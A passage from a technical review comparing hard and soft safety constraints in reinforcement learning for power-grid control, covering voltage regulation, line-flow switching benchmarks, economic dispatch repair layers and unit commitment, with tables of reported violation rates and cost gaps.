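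The regression's average error was 0.00138 p.u., and the layer left no margin for this error. If the regression overestimates voltage as often as it underestimates it, a correction that puts the predicted voltage exactly on a limit will leave the real voltage outside that limit about half the time. No violations occurred in the test week, which suggests that the layer rarely had to act.

A learned layer can also make results worse. Hou and colleagues added one to DDPG that learned its linear model from random actions. It averaged 19 violations and had a cost gap of 67.1%, compared with 15 violations and 37.2% for DDPG with only a penalty. They attribute this to the poor model, which pushed actions in the wrong direction and so degraded the policy's training data. Mylonas and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their regression to power-flow calculations for a wide range of loads. A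 real community of battery owners would have to collect that data from meters on all 33 buses.

The method in *Physics-informed distributed reinforcement learning for privacy-aware voltage regulation* (Liu, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) needs only data from each household's own meter. The meter represents the rest of the grid as a single voltage source behind one impedance, corrects the resulting voltage estimate with fitted functions, and trains a battery controller on it. Neighbours exchange a scaling factor so that their batteries do not all charge or discharge too much at once. The method reduced violations by about 80%. It needs no network model, but it lacks the guarantee that a projection provides.

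### How much penalty tuning can achieve

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *RL2* how strongly a soft constraint depends on its penalty. They gave a large language model a description of the grid's limits and had it write the penalty functions as code. A soft actor-critic (SAC) agent trained with these functions for 500 episodes. The language model then revised the functions using the agent's cost and violations on a typical day, and the cycle repeated. They tested the method on feeders with 33 and 69 buses, each with two diesel generators, two solar plants and two batteries, and divided each day into 96 steps.

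On the 33-bus feeder, replacing the first penalty with the final one cut the share of bus voltages outside the band from 8.5% to 0.14%, averaged over the day and five training runs. The operating cost hardly changed, rising from 27% to 28% above the optimiser's. On the 69-bus feeder, the share fell from 4.5% to 0.11%, but the operating cost rose from 7% to 26% above the optimiser's. The optimiser had no violations on either feeder.

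These shares count individual bus voltages, so they are lower than a violation rate per time step would be. On the 33-bus feeder, 0.14% is about 4.4 violations a day. If each occurs in a different step, the policy breaks a limit in 4.6% of steps. The tuning also used the typical day, so performance on new days could be worse.

Even so, better penalties reduced violations by a factor of 40 to 60 with no change to the learning algorithm. The DF-SRL study used a single weight, and Mylonas and colleagues used a weight of €1, so we can infer little from either about how well a well-tuned penalty could work on those feeders.

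An adaptive multiplier does not remove the need for tuning. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, voltages on the standard test days almost always stayed within limits, even with no control. Under tighter limits, an uncontrolled feeder violated them in 8.73 steps per episode. Separately trained PPO agents reduced this to 4.91, a simple voltage-droop rule to 5.97, and Lagrangian agents only to 7.94. The Lagrangian agents also failed to reduce line losses on the standard days, so they had apparently learned to do very little. If violations were as rare in training as on those days, the multiplier had almost no violations to respond to.

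### A learned recourse policy

In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) compared their method with soft baselines tuned by grid search. They used a 123-bus feeder with three soft open points, which are power-electronic links between parts of the network. The controller aims to balance the three phases by using these links to move power from one phase to another. It acts every three minutes and must keep voltages within a narrow band of 0.97 to 1.03 p.u.

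Each device has two policy networks. The first proposes an action, and a classifier scores the joint proposal of all three devices. If the score indicates a violation, a second network, the recourse policy, replaces the proposal. The recourse policy takes the rejected action as input, so it can respond to the device that caused the problem. The method uses optimisation only before deployment, when a nonlinear OPF solver supplies examples for the first policy to imitate. At run time it resembles a shield, but both the check and the fallback are neural networks. The classifier doesn't check the replacement, so an unsafe one would reach the equipment.

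This gives a probabilistic guarantee at best. The classifier trains on the loss $\max(0,\,1-yC)$, where $C$ is its score and $y$ is 1 for a safe action and −1 for an unsafe one. An unsafe action with a positive score has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss is an upper bound on the chance of a violation per step, provided that every replacement also has a positive score. An average loss of 0.01 would allow violations in 1% of steps, or nearly five a day at three-minute intervals.

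All methods trained for 13,440 steps in eight parallel simulators and used the same module to keep the devices within their power limits. On eight test days, the recourse method broke a voltage limit in about two of 3,840 steps (0.05%), by at most 0.004 p.u. Its average reward was 3% below the OPF solution's. The safest soft baseline, a Lagrangian method whose multiplier also responds to the trend and running total of violations, had a reward 6% below the OPF solution's.

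Hussain and colleagues measure safety by multiplying the total size of violations by their frequency. The recourse method scored 0.006 and the best Lagrangian method 0.076, about 13 times as much. Because the score is a product, this could mean violations that are about 3.6 times as frequent and 3.6 times as large in total. A standard Lagrangian method scored 5.1, slightly worse than TD3 without any safety mechanism, which scored 4.6. Changing the multiplier rule therefore changed the score by a factor of 67, compared with 13 for moving from the better rule to the recourse method.

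The safety figures that Hussain and colleagues report are inconsistent unless one of them has an unstated definition. They give an average excess of 0.00235 p.u. per step, summed over the grid, which comes to about 9 p.u. over 3,840 steps. But they report an excess in only two steps, of at most 0.004 p.u. per phase, and two such steps cannot add up to 9 p.u. on a feeder of this size. They also don't specify whether the test used the recourse policy or only the first policy.

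The first policy took 6 milliseconds per decision, or 11 with the classifier and recourse. The OPF solver took 11 to 25 minutes to solve one day and sometimes failed to converge. When it converged, it averaged 1.4 to 3.1 seconds for each of the day's 480 steps, much less than the three minutes available per step. Its convergence failures are therefore a stronger argument against relying on it than its speed.

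### Corrections only during training

*A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) tests whether a policy can learn from corrections and then work without them. The 13-node test feeder has batteries and switched capacitor banks, and its controller acts 24 times a day. During training, a module that imitates a human operator simulates each action the policy proposes. If the simulation predicts a violation, the module switches capacitors or adjusts battery power according to how strongly each affects the voltage. The policy learns to imitate the corrected action and receives a lower reward for the rejected one. Violations also incur a penalty scaled by an adaptive multiplier.

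All tests ran over 50 simulated days, without corrections. Lagrangian SAC left 0.41% of voltages outside the band, compared with 0.49% for plain SAC, but its worst violation was larger, at 0.011 p.u. compared with 0.008 p.u. The policy trained with both corrections and a Lagrange multiplier had no violations and the lowest line losses, about 18% below those of Lagrangian SAC.

This result supports Yu and colleagues' case for removing a shield after training, but the quadrotor policy of Yun and colleagues failed without its projection. The difference may arise because Akter and Nazaripouya train their policy on both the rejected and the corrected action. The evidence is still limited. With no violations in 50 independent days, the true share of days with a violation could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, and the largest deviation came within about 0.001 p.u. of the limit.

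The test may also have disadvantaged the baselines, because every policy sampled its actions at random instead of taking the most likely one.

### The results side by side

The cost gaps in the table measure different quantities: flexible power for Hou and colleagues, earnings for Mylonas and colleagues, operating cost for Yang, Lin and colleagues, and reward for Hussain and colleagues. They can therefore be meaningfully compared only within a study.

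| Study and feeder | Controller | Violations in tests | Gap to optimiser | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, 18 nodes | Layer from network data | 0 in 30 days | 11.6% | 0.30 s |
| | TD3 with fixed penalty | 14 on average | 35.9% | 0.16 s |
| | DDPG with learned layer | 19 on average | 67.1% | 0.26 s |
| Mylonas and colleagues, 33 buses | Layer from regression | 0 in 7 days | 12% | not given |
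| | Same algorithm with penalty | 1 in 7 days | 15% | not given |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues, 33 buses | First penalty | 8.5% of voltages | 27% | not given |
| | Final penalty | 0.14% of voltages | 28% | not given |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues, 69 buses | First penalty | 4.5% of voltages | 7% | not given |
| | Final penalty | 0.11% of voltages | 26% | not given |
| Hussain and colleagues, 123 buses | Learned recourse | 0.05% of steps, up to 0.004 p.u. | 3% | 6–11 ms |
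| | Best Lagrangian baseline | safety score 13 times as high | 6% | not given |
| Akter and Nazaripouya, 13 nodes | Lagrangian SAC | 0.41% of voltages, up to 0.011 p.u. | not given | not given |
| | Trained with corrections | 0 in 50 days | not given | not given |

No study in the table compares an optimisation layer with a carefully tuned penalty on the same feeder. The two studies with a layer each used a single fixed penalty weight, and the two that tuned soft constraints most carefully had no layer. There is good evidence that layers prevent violations, at least when their voltage model is accurate, but much weaker evidence of how much better they would perform than a good soft policy.

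The layers were also built or trained with unusually good information about the simulated grids. DF-SRL's layer used the simulated feeder's line data, Mylonas and colleagues fitted their regression to power-flow calculations for the test feeder, and Akter and Nazaripouya's training module previewed actions in the simulator. Zero violations under these conditions do not show how well a layer works when its model differs from the actual grid.

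Errors in the line data could cause a voltage violation larger than the safety margin. As a rough example, suppose the substation is at 1.00 p.u. and a layer with DF-SRL's margin of 0.001 p.u. allows a predicted voltage drop of 0.049 p.u. If the layer's values for line resistance and reactance are 10% too low, the real drop is 0.054 p.u. and the voltage settles at about 0.946 p.u., which is below the limit by 0.004 p.u., four times the margin.

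Hou et al. and Mylonas et al. count violations after correction. This is the right measure for a controller that always runs with its correction layer, but it doesn't show how often the layer corrected an action or what the policy would do if the layer failed. Akter and Nazaripouya count training violations after correction and test violations without it, and they note that the low training figures do not establish that the policy is safe on its own.

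### Voltage recovery after a fault

In all these experiments the voltage settles between decisions, but after a short circuit the controller has to act while the voltage is still changing. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for this case in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*. The policy disconnects customers so that the voltage recovers as required, to 0.8 p.u. within 0.33 seconds of the fault's end, 0.9 p.u. within 0.5 seconds and 0.95 p.u. within 1.5 seconds.

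The method is a soft constraint. It subtracts from the reward a multiple of

$$B=\sum_i \frac{1}{\big(V_i-V_{\text{lim}}(t)\big)^2},$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$ and $V_{\text{lim}}(t)$ is the lower limit at time $t$. The penalty grows without bound as a voltage approaches the limit. Vu and colleagues argue that a policy with a finite expected reward therefore almost surely never crosses it.

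The argument fails in a simulation with discrete time steps, because the voltage can jump across the limit to where the penalty is finite again. The limit also rises from 0.8 to 0.9 p.u. half a second after the fault. A voltage of 0.85 p.u. is then 0.05 below the limit instead of 0.05 above it, but its contribution to $B$ is 400 in both cases. Other terms in the reward penalise low voltage, including a penalty of 1,000 for any step below 0.95 p.u. more than four seconds after the fault. The barrier mainly encourages the policy to keep some distance from the limit.

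The experiments used the 39-bus New England grid. The policy could disconnect up to 20% of the load at each of three buses in one step. It trained on nine scenarios that combined three fault locations with three fault durations, including zero (no fault). In a test with a fault from the training set, a policy trained without the barrier left three buses below 0.9 p.u. after half a second and two below 0.95 p.u. after 1.5 seconds. With the barrier, all four monitored buses recovered in time. The barrier policy also did better after a fault at a bus that had no faults in training.

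Vu and colleagues show voltage curves for these two faults but no violation rates over a larger set of faults. They also don't compare how much load the two policies disconnected, so the faster recovery may come from cutting off more customers.

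## Simulation experiments on line flows

Transmission operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing generator output (redispatch) or by switching the network. Standard optimisation works well for redispatch but is hard to apply to switching, so most of the experiments here test whether a learned policy can do the switching.

### Changing generation or switching the network

Suppose two generators at substation A produce 80 MW and 70 MW, and the combined 150 MW flows to substation B over two parallel lines, each rated at 90 MW. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactance. If the second line has twice the reactance of the first, the lines carry 100 and 50 MW, and the first has a loading of 1.11.

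Redispatch would move 15 MW of output from A to B, which would lower the flows to 90 and 45 MW. If the replacement power costs €40 more per MWh, the redispatch would cost €600 an hour.

Switching can solve the problem without changing any generator's output. Many substations have two busbars, which are conductors that connect lines, generators and loads. An operator can put the first line and the 80 MW generator on one busbar, and the second line and the 70 MW generator on the other. The lines then carry 80 and 70 MW, both below their ratings. Disconnecting the overloaded line would make things worse, because the other line would carry all 150 MW.

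The split also leaves the 70 MW generator with only one connection to the grid, which it loses if the second line fails. Switching may also wear out equipment, and engineers disagree about how often they can safely operate each component. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) trains an agent with an adjustable preference between switching and redispatch. The paper predicts smaller savings in practice than in simulation, partly because operators may choose redispatch over switching actions that bring little benefit.

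### Why switching is hard to optimise

For a fixed layout, a solver can quickly find the cheapest redispatch using the linear model $f=Hp$. An optimisation that also chooses the layout needs binary variables for the switches, and $H$ depends on their values.

A substation with two busbars and $n$ connected elements has $2^{n-1}-1$ alternatives to its current layout, since each element can go on either busbar and swapping the two busbars gives the same layout. The number of alternatives therefore grows exponentially with the number of elements, from 63 for seven elements to 65,535 for 17.

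A widely used test grid with 36 substations allows 66,978 single actions. If simulating one takes 10 milliseconds, testing them all takes 11 minutes, but the controller must decide every five minutes. Testing all 4.5 billion sequences of two actions would take more than a year. Sequences matter because equipment needs a cooldown period after each operation, so an action that helps now can rule out a better one later.

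Solvers can handle restricted versions of the problem. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* cites one method that optimises line switching under the full power-flow equations but ignores later effects, and another that uses a linear model and guards against single failures. At full scale, operators still choose layouts by hand from past experience. A trained policy can pick an action in milliseconds because the search took place during training, and this is the strongest practical argument for learning in grid control. However, none of the benchmark experiments below includes a solver as a baseline, so they don't show whether learning does better than one on the restricted versions.

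### A benchmark built with grid operators

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot et al., 2025) is a benchmark designed with the transmission operators RTE in France, National Grid ESO in Great Britain and 50Hertz in Germany. It runs on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, with synthetic but realistic demand and generation. An episode lasts a month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps, but ends early if supply cannot meet demand or part of the grid becomes disconnected.

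The benchmark has seven base grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. All include scheduled maintenance, and four add an "opponent" that disconnects lines at random without warning. The designers built 32 switching tasks and seven redispatch tasks from these grids. The easiest switching tasks offer 50 actions and the hardest more than 73,000. The designers chose the actions for each level by running simulations for 72 hours and ranking actions by how long the grid kept running, so a policy on the easiest level chooses from actions that a search has already shortlisted.

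Two optional rules imitate human operators. The idle rule calls the policy only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity, and otherwise does nothing. The recovery rule also restores the original layout, one substation at a time, once loading has fallen.

A further 64 tasks add constraints. One constraint counts unmet demand and islanding, meaning the separation of part of the grid, and has a budget of zero. The other has the cost

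$$C(t)=\sum_{\ell}\big(O_{\ell,t}+D_{\ell,t}\big),$$

where $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is above its thermal limit, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected it because of an overload. Disconnection follows when an overload lasts more than two steps. The total over the month must stay below a fixed budget.

The table gives the share of the month that PPO survived in training, averaged over five runs. The switching results are for the easiest level, with 50 actions.

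| Grid | Switching, PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule | Redispatch, PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% | 17% |
| 36, with random failures | 6% | 17% | 29% | 8% |
| 118, maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% | 18% |
| 118, with random failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% | 25% |

Without rules, PPO was the only one of the three algorithms to learn a good switching policy on the smallest grid. SAC survived 17% of the month, and deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, survived 7%. The idle rule raised DQN's survival to 86%, so not acting unnecessarily accounted for much of the gain. On the three larger grids, the recovery rule, which restores the original layout, did better than the idle rule with all three algorithms. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues observe that idling works better, but their figures support this only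 for the 14-bus grid.

The results on the larger grids are poor even though the policies had only 50 preselected actions. On the hardest 118-bus grid, the survival rates of 4% and 18% of a month amount to about one day and five days. The tables don't include a do-nothing controller, but a later benchmark, *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), does. It divides similar grids among several agents, each responsible for its own substations. On its 118-bus grid, the do-nothing controller survived for 29% of a week, or about two days. PPO without rules may therefore have been worse than no control at all, although the two test set-ups differ.

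The later benchmark also shows that rules that help in one setup can hurt in another. On the 14-bus grid, a multi-agent version of PPO called MAPPO survived 79% of the month in tests on two years of data, compared with 38% for a single PPO agent and 18% for doing nothing. Adding the idle rule cut MAPPO's survival in training to about 20%. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues explain that the rule gave the agents fewer chances to practise coordinated changes across several zones. Single-agent PPO did much worse here than in the earlier benchmark, where it chose from a shortlist of 50 actions instead of the full set of about 200. This suggests that the shortlist had made the task considerably easier.

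On the 118-bus grid, MAPPO failed at switching and rarely lasted more than a few steps. Redispatch on the same grid went better, with PPO surviving 67% of the week and MAPPO 58%, compared with 34% for a rule that only reconnects lines. These percentages are much higher than the redispatch results in the table partly because the episodes are a quarter as long. Surviving 67% of a week means 4.7 days, while 18% of a month is about five. So far, learning on large grids has worked best for redispatch, which conventional optimisation also handles well.

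### Lagrangian agents and the overload limit

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues tested Lagrangian PPO on the 14-bus grid with 50 actions. It controlled the grid poorly, often exceeded its cost budgets, and had more severe overloads than the agents trained without a constraint.

These "unconstrained" agents had a soft constraint, because their reward included a fixed penalty for overloaded and disconnected lines. The experiment therefore compares a fixed penalty with an adaptive multiplier, and the fixed penalty did better.

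The researchers suggest that the constrained agents had trouble learning to control the grid at all, and that their generally poor control caused the overloads. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the set-up allows other explanations.

One difficulty is the zero budget for unmet demand and islanding. An episode ends as soon as either occurs, so its total cost is about the same whether the grid collapses on the first day or the last. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as some episodes fail, but the cost it multiplies gives the agent little information about how to survive longer. The duality theorem for Lagrangian methods also does not cover a zero budget.

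The overload budget may be very tight too. The paper's main text and appendix appear inconsistent about which constraint had a budget of 0 and which had 50. The later benchmark uses 50 for overloads. If a disconnected line adds to the cost at every step until it is reconnected, as the formula implies, one line out for just over four hours would use up a monthly budget of 50. If the overload budget was 0, one brief overload would exceed it.

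The discount factor of 0.9 could also matter, because it gives an event 100 minutes away only 12% of the weight of an immediate one. Training therefore rewards the policy little for preventing overloads that build up over hours.

Separating these explanations would require runs with looser budgets, other discount factors and different multiplier rules. The multiplier rule alone made a large difference in the voltage study by Hussain and colleagues. The line-flow experiment also has no reported run that combines Lagrangian PPO with the idle rule, and no reported constrained results on larger grids. It is good evidence that a standard Lagrangian method can fail on a small grid, but not that every soft constraint would.

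The later benchmark, by contrast, reports promising constraint satisfaction but poor control. In tests on the 14-bus grid, the Lagrangian agents survived between 1% and 19% of the month, and the best of them lasted about as long as an agent that does nothing. The low overload results are less encouraging than they seem, because an agent that survives 1% of the month runs the grid for under seven hours and has little time to accumulate overloads. Each early collapse also violates the other constraint, on islanding and unmet demand, since an episode ends early only when one of these occurs. The agents with that constraint tended to settle on a single change of layout that increased the spare capacity on the lines.

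### Line and voltage limits in one safety cost

The March 2026 study *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* also uses soft constraints for switching, on Grid2Op grids with 36 and 118 substations. Its algorithm, Safety-SAC, adds a cost critic to SAC. The critic estimates future safety cost, which the study defines as a weighted sum of voltage violations and overloads. Safety-SAC penalises the policy when this estimate exceeds a tolerated level.

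The full method also uses a language model during training. Every 200 steps, the language model reviews past actions that earned a low reward and proposes alternatives. The simulator tests each valid proposal, and the result is added to the training data alongside the original experience. Using the language model raises training time from about 5 hours to about 35, but the policy runs without it in operation.

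The comparison includes plain SAC, physics-guided RL and ACE. Physics-guided RL simulates a few corrective actions one step ahead whenever the grid is unsafe and trains on the best one. ACE is an earlier method that uses a language model to suggest actions but does not explicitly account for safety. The rates below are shares of time steps with at least one violation.

| Grid | Method | Overload | Voltage violation | Steps survived |
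|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | SAC | 2.49% | 7.07% | 518 |
| | Physics-guided RL | 0.45% | 3.99% | 514 |
| | ACE | 1.38% | 2.46% | 619 |
| | ACE with Safety-SAC | 1.50% | 3.67% | 684 |
| | Full method | 0.82% | 1.44% | 1,028 |
| 118 | SAC | 1.03% | 4.34% | 92 |
| | Physics-guided RL | 0.94% | 4.98% | 69 |
| | ACE | 0.85% | 6.79% | 190 |
| | ACE with Safety-SAC | 0.49% | 3.11% | 271 |
| | Full method | 0.42% | 1.73% | 357 |

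The full method kept both grids running longest and had the lowest violation rates, except for overloads on the 36-bus grid. Training on simulated corrections cut overloads there to 0.45%, but kept the grid running for only half as long. The best result on the 118-bus grid was 357 steps, or only about 30 hours.

Adding Safety-SAC to ACE raised both violation rates on the 36-bus grid and lowered both on the 118-bus grid. The paper suggests that the safety critic penalises some actions too heavily on the smaller grid, but under the printed settings the penalty would always be zero. It applies only when the critic's output exceeds the tolerated level of 1, and that output always lies between 0 and 1. The update for the Lagrange multiplier uses the same excess, so it would also be zero. Unless the settings contain a misprint, the safety critic could affect the policy only indirectly, through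 the part of the network that it shares with the reward critic.

Training also gives voltage violations a weight of 0.9 and overloads 0.1, while the composite safety score used for evaluation reverses these weights. Five of the ten composite scores don't match the formula. For ACE on the 118-bus grid, the stated rates give 1.44, not the reported 0.96, which makes ACE the worst of the five methods instead of the third worst. The full method's average survival of 1,028 steps on the 36-bus grid is longer than the 864-step test episodes the paper describes.

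A further comparison covers twelve months on the 36-bus grid. Without control, the grid typically ran for 30 to 100 hours a week. With the trained policy, it ran for nearly all 168 hours, and voltage violations fell by 70% to 90%. However, the days shown come from the weeks when the policy performed best, so it would do less well than this in an ordinary week.

The study therefore offers reasonable evidence that corrected examples help a policy learn to switch, as they did in Akter and Nazaripouya's voltage experiment, but little evidence about the weighted safety cost.

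### What the power-network contests showed

In 2019 RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests in which teams submit agents to run a simulated grid. The 2020 robustness track used the 36-bus grid, where agents had roughly 67,000 switching actions and could also use redispatch. An adversary disconnected lines almost at random. After acting on a line or substation, the agent had to wait before acting on it again.

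*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) analyses a strong entry to this track by the team Binbinchen. Training began with a search that simulated switching actions on stressed grids and kept a short list of useful ones. A greedy rule then simulated every action on the list and applied the one that gave the lowest maximum line loading. A neural network learned to imitate this rule, and PPO trained it further. In operation, the agent acted only when lines were heavily loaded, and it simulated the network's highest-ranked actions before choosing one.

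The policy narrows the choice, and the simulator checks the result. This resembles the one-step shield in the hierarchical reinforcement-learning study, so it counts as an optimisation-based constraint in the same broad sense. The PPO baselines in *RL2Grid* apply the policy's choice without such a check, which may be one reason they did poorly on the 36-bus grid.

The 2023 analysis also modified the agent to favour actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed, and to return the grid to its original layout when possible. These changes raised the score by 27% for the rule-based version, which relies on simulation alone. The learned and rule-based agents then performed about equally well, but the learned one needed much less computation.

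Other teams used optimisation directly. One entry to the 2023 contest combined it with reinforcement learning and expert rules in a multi-agent framework. This suits the problem because an optimiser can compute the redispatch once a policy has chosen the layout.

The contests are less useful for comparing types of constraint. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues note that entrants used their own input features and very small sets of actions, often without explaining how they chose them. Each contest also used different demand and generation data, so scores from different years aren't comparable. None of the contests limited total violations, so an agent could score well by keeping the grid running through repeated short overloads. When agents checked actions by simulation, they used the same grid model that then determined the actions' effects, so the main sources of error were the forecasts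 and the adversary's next move. Agents in a real control room would not have this advantage.

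## Experiments on scheduling, supply balance and reserves

Supply balance and reserve requirements apply to all generators together, so whether one generator's output is acceptable depends on the others. Voltage limits, by contrast, apply at single buses, and thermal limits apply on single lines. Researchers have tested learned methods on two problems with supply balance and reserve requirements. Economic dispatch sets the output of generators that are already running, usually every few minutes. Unit commitment decides hours ahead which generators will run.

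### How a reserve requirement couples generators

Suppose three generators can each produce up to 100 MW, demand is 220 MW, and the operator requires 70 MW of reserve. Each generator can offer at most 30 MW of reserve, because it can raise its output only so fast. The reserve of generator $g$ is

$$r_g=\min(\overline r_g,\ \overline p_g-p_g),$$

where $p_g$ is its output, $\overline p_g$ its maximum output and $\overline r_g$ its reserve cap.

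Three generators producing 100, 80 and 40 MW meet demand but leave reserves of 0, 20 and 30 MW, or 50 MW in total. The third generator has 60 MW of unused capacity, but only 30 MW of it counts as reserve. Moving 20 MW of output from the first generator to the third changes the outputs to 80, 80 and 60 MW and raises the total reserve to 70 MW. The third generator's reserve stays at 30 MW because it still has 40 MW of unused capacity.

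If the first generator is the cheapest, this move increases fuel cost. A policy that minimises only fuel cost therefore tends to run cheap generators at full output and leave too little reserve.

### Repair layers for economic dispatch

Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*, build the reserve requirement into a neural network called E2ELR (End-to-End Learning and Repair). The network predicts an output for every generator from the demand at every bus, and two layers of simple arithmetic then correct the prediction. Each dispatch has no effect on the next, so this is not reinforcement learning.

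The balance layer makes total output equal demand $D$. If output is too low, every generator increases by the same fraction $\eta$ of its unused capacity:

$$\tilde p_g=p_g+\eta\,(\overline p_g-p_g),\qquad \eta=\frac{D-\sum_g p_g}{\sum_g(\overline p_g-p_g)}.$$

If output is too high, the layer scales every generator down in proportion. If output is too low, it raises each generator by the same fraction $\eta$ of its unused capacity. For example, a proposal of 100, 75 and 25 MW is 20 MW short and leaves 100 MW unused, so $\eta=0.2$ and the outputs become 100, 80 and 40 MW.

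The reserve layer then shifts output between generators without changing the total. A generator producing more than $\overline p_g-\overline r_g$, or 70 MW in the example, gains 1 MW of reserve for each megawatt it cuts. A generator below that level can raise its output to 70 MW without losing reserve. The first two generators can cut 30 and 10 MW, and the third can add 30 MW. The dispatch is 20 MW short of reserve, which is half of the 40 MW the first two can cut, so the layer cuts each by half of its available amount. This brings them to 85 and 75 MW and raises the third to 60 MW, with reserves of 15, 25 and 30 MW.

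This layer meets the reserve requirement whenever any dispatch could meet it. It can fall short only when every generator already provides its full reserve cap or when no generator has unused capacity beyond its cap. In the second case, all unused capacity counts as reserve, and demand determines the total. The example has 80 MW unused, so no dispatch could meet a requirement of 85 MW, and the layer would stop at 80 MW.

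The guarantee covers generator limits, supply balance and total reserve, but not line limits. Following practice in US electricity markets, E2ELR treats line limits as soft and penalises overloads at $1,500 per MW. Shifting output to create reserve can therefore overload a line. Having enough total reserve also doesn't ensure that the lines could carry it to where it is needed after a failure.

### How close E2ELR comes to the optimum

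One version of E2ELR learned to imitate a solver's dispatches. A self-supervised version learned to minimise the cost of its own dispatches, needed no solved examples, and did better on all six test grids. The table gives the self-supervised version's average cost above the optimum on 5,000 test cases per grid, with reserve requirements included. DC3 is an earlier method that reduces violations through repeated gradient steps. The plain network has no correction for balance or reserve.

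| Buses | E2ELR | DC3 | Plain network | Plain network, repaired after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.78% | 2.80% | 46% | 4.5% |
| 1,354 | 0.68% | 2.61% | 65% | 4.6% |
| 6,470 | 1.68% | 3.04% | 55% | 9.8% |
| 9,241 | 0.29% | 0.93% | 45% | 4.3% |
| 13,659 | 0.19% | 0.91% | 61% | 21% |
| 30,000 | 0.33% | 0.71% | 94% | 10% |

These figures include penalties of $3,500 per MW of imbalance and $1,100 per MW of missing reserve. The plain network never balanced supply and demand, which explains much of its high cost. Adding the two layers after training removes those violations but leaves costs 4% to 21% above the optimum. Training through the layers therefore reduces costs further, because the network learns which proposals lead to cheap dispatches after correction.

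The paper reports that E2ELR outperforms other methods by a factor of ten or more, but E2ELR's gaps are only about two to five times smaller than DC3's. The two methods differ more clearly in feasibility. The self-supervised DC3 balanced supply in every case on the smallest grid but in only 5% of cases on the 6,470-bus French grid, although its imbalances were usually small.

The reserve test may have been fairly easy. Together, the generators could offer reserve equal to five times the size of the largest generator, while the requirement was only one to two times that size. Adding the requirement barely changed E2ELR's cost gaps on most grids.

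Guaranteeing feasibility also doesn't make a dispatch cheap. The comparison without reserves included LOOP, which uses a gauge map, the technique that Tabas and Zhang apply to frequency control. LOOP's dispatches broke no hard limits, but those from its self-supervised version cost 32% to 53% more than the optimum. Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck attribute the extra cost to the shape of the map, which they say left training stuck at a poor solution.

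Speed is the main reason to use such a network. On the largest grid, E2ELR took 12 milliseconds on a GPU for a batch of 256 cases, while a solver on one CPU thread took 4.7 seconds for a single case. The two layers were about a thousand times as fast as an exact projection. This speed makes it practical to estimate the risk of shortages by simulating hundreds of thousands of dispatches.

Penalties are a weaker alternative. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) reports that adjusting penalty weights during training can substantially reduce violations, but that the resulting networks almost always violate some constraint on new cases.

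A reinforcement-learning policy could use the same layers, since they accept any dispatch within the generators' limits. However, the policy would usually learn from estimated returns rather than a known cost formula, so it might not come as close to the optimum. The layers also treat each dispatch separately and do not limit how fast output can change between dispatches.

### Safe-learning algorithms on unit commitment

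Unit commitment adds on/off decisions that restrict the choices available for hours afterwards. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on a 24-hour schedule for five generators. The task has a single-bus version and a version with four buses and five lines.

The safety cost covers minimum up and down times (how long a generator must stay on or off after switching) and ramp limits (how fast its output may change). The four-bus version adds line capacity. Reserve shortfalls and unmet demand reduce the reward at a fixed price instead of adding to the safety cost, so a policy can have no safety cost and still hold too little reserve.

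The environment corrects forbidden switches and ramps before they take effect. The safety cost is therefore based on the actions a policy proposes, while the voltage studies with projection layers counted the violations left after correction.

Operating cost in the table includes charges for unmet demand and missing reserve. The single-bus figures are relative to the optimum, and the four-bus figures to the cheapest learned policy.

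| Algorithm | Extra operating cost, single bus | Safety cost | Extra operating cost, four buses | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11% | 9.2 | 76% | 4.2 |
| FOCOPS | 12% | 0 | 88% | 0 |
| SAC-PID | 13% | 42 | 24% | 153 |
| CPO | 20% | 5.6 | 2% | 0 |
| OnCRPO | 20% | 8.6 | 0% | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 51% | 153 | 32% | 196 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 71% | 108 | 83% | 216 |
| P3O | 182% | 0 | 230% | 0 |

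FOCOPS, which limits how far each update may change the policy, was the best method on the single-bus grid if violations are unacceptable. On the four-bus grid, its cost was almost twice that of OnCRPO, which switches between improving the reward and reducing violations. So a ranking from one small grid may not hold on another.

P3O is the exact-penalty method from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It had no safety cost on either grid, but its operating cost on the single-bus grid was almost three times the optimum. An exact penalty does not change the constrained optimum, so training evidently did not reach it.

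Most of the remaining violations were of ramp limits. DDPG-Lagrangian removed most of its violations within ten training epochs but kept exceeding the ramp-up limit. Both SAC variants continued to break the ramp-up and ramp-down limits much more than the other methods. The safety costs of 5 to 9 for CPO, OnCRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are within the benchmark's budget of 25, so these policies count as feasible even though they still selected actions that would break limits. Both tasks are deterministic, so these results don't show how the policies would handle unexpected demand.

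### Why agents switched on too many generators

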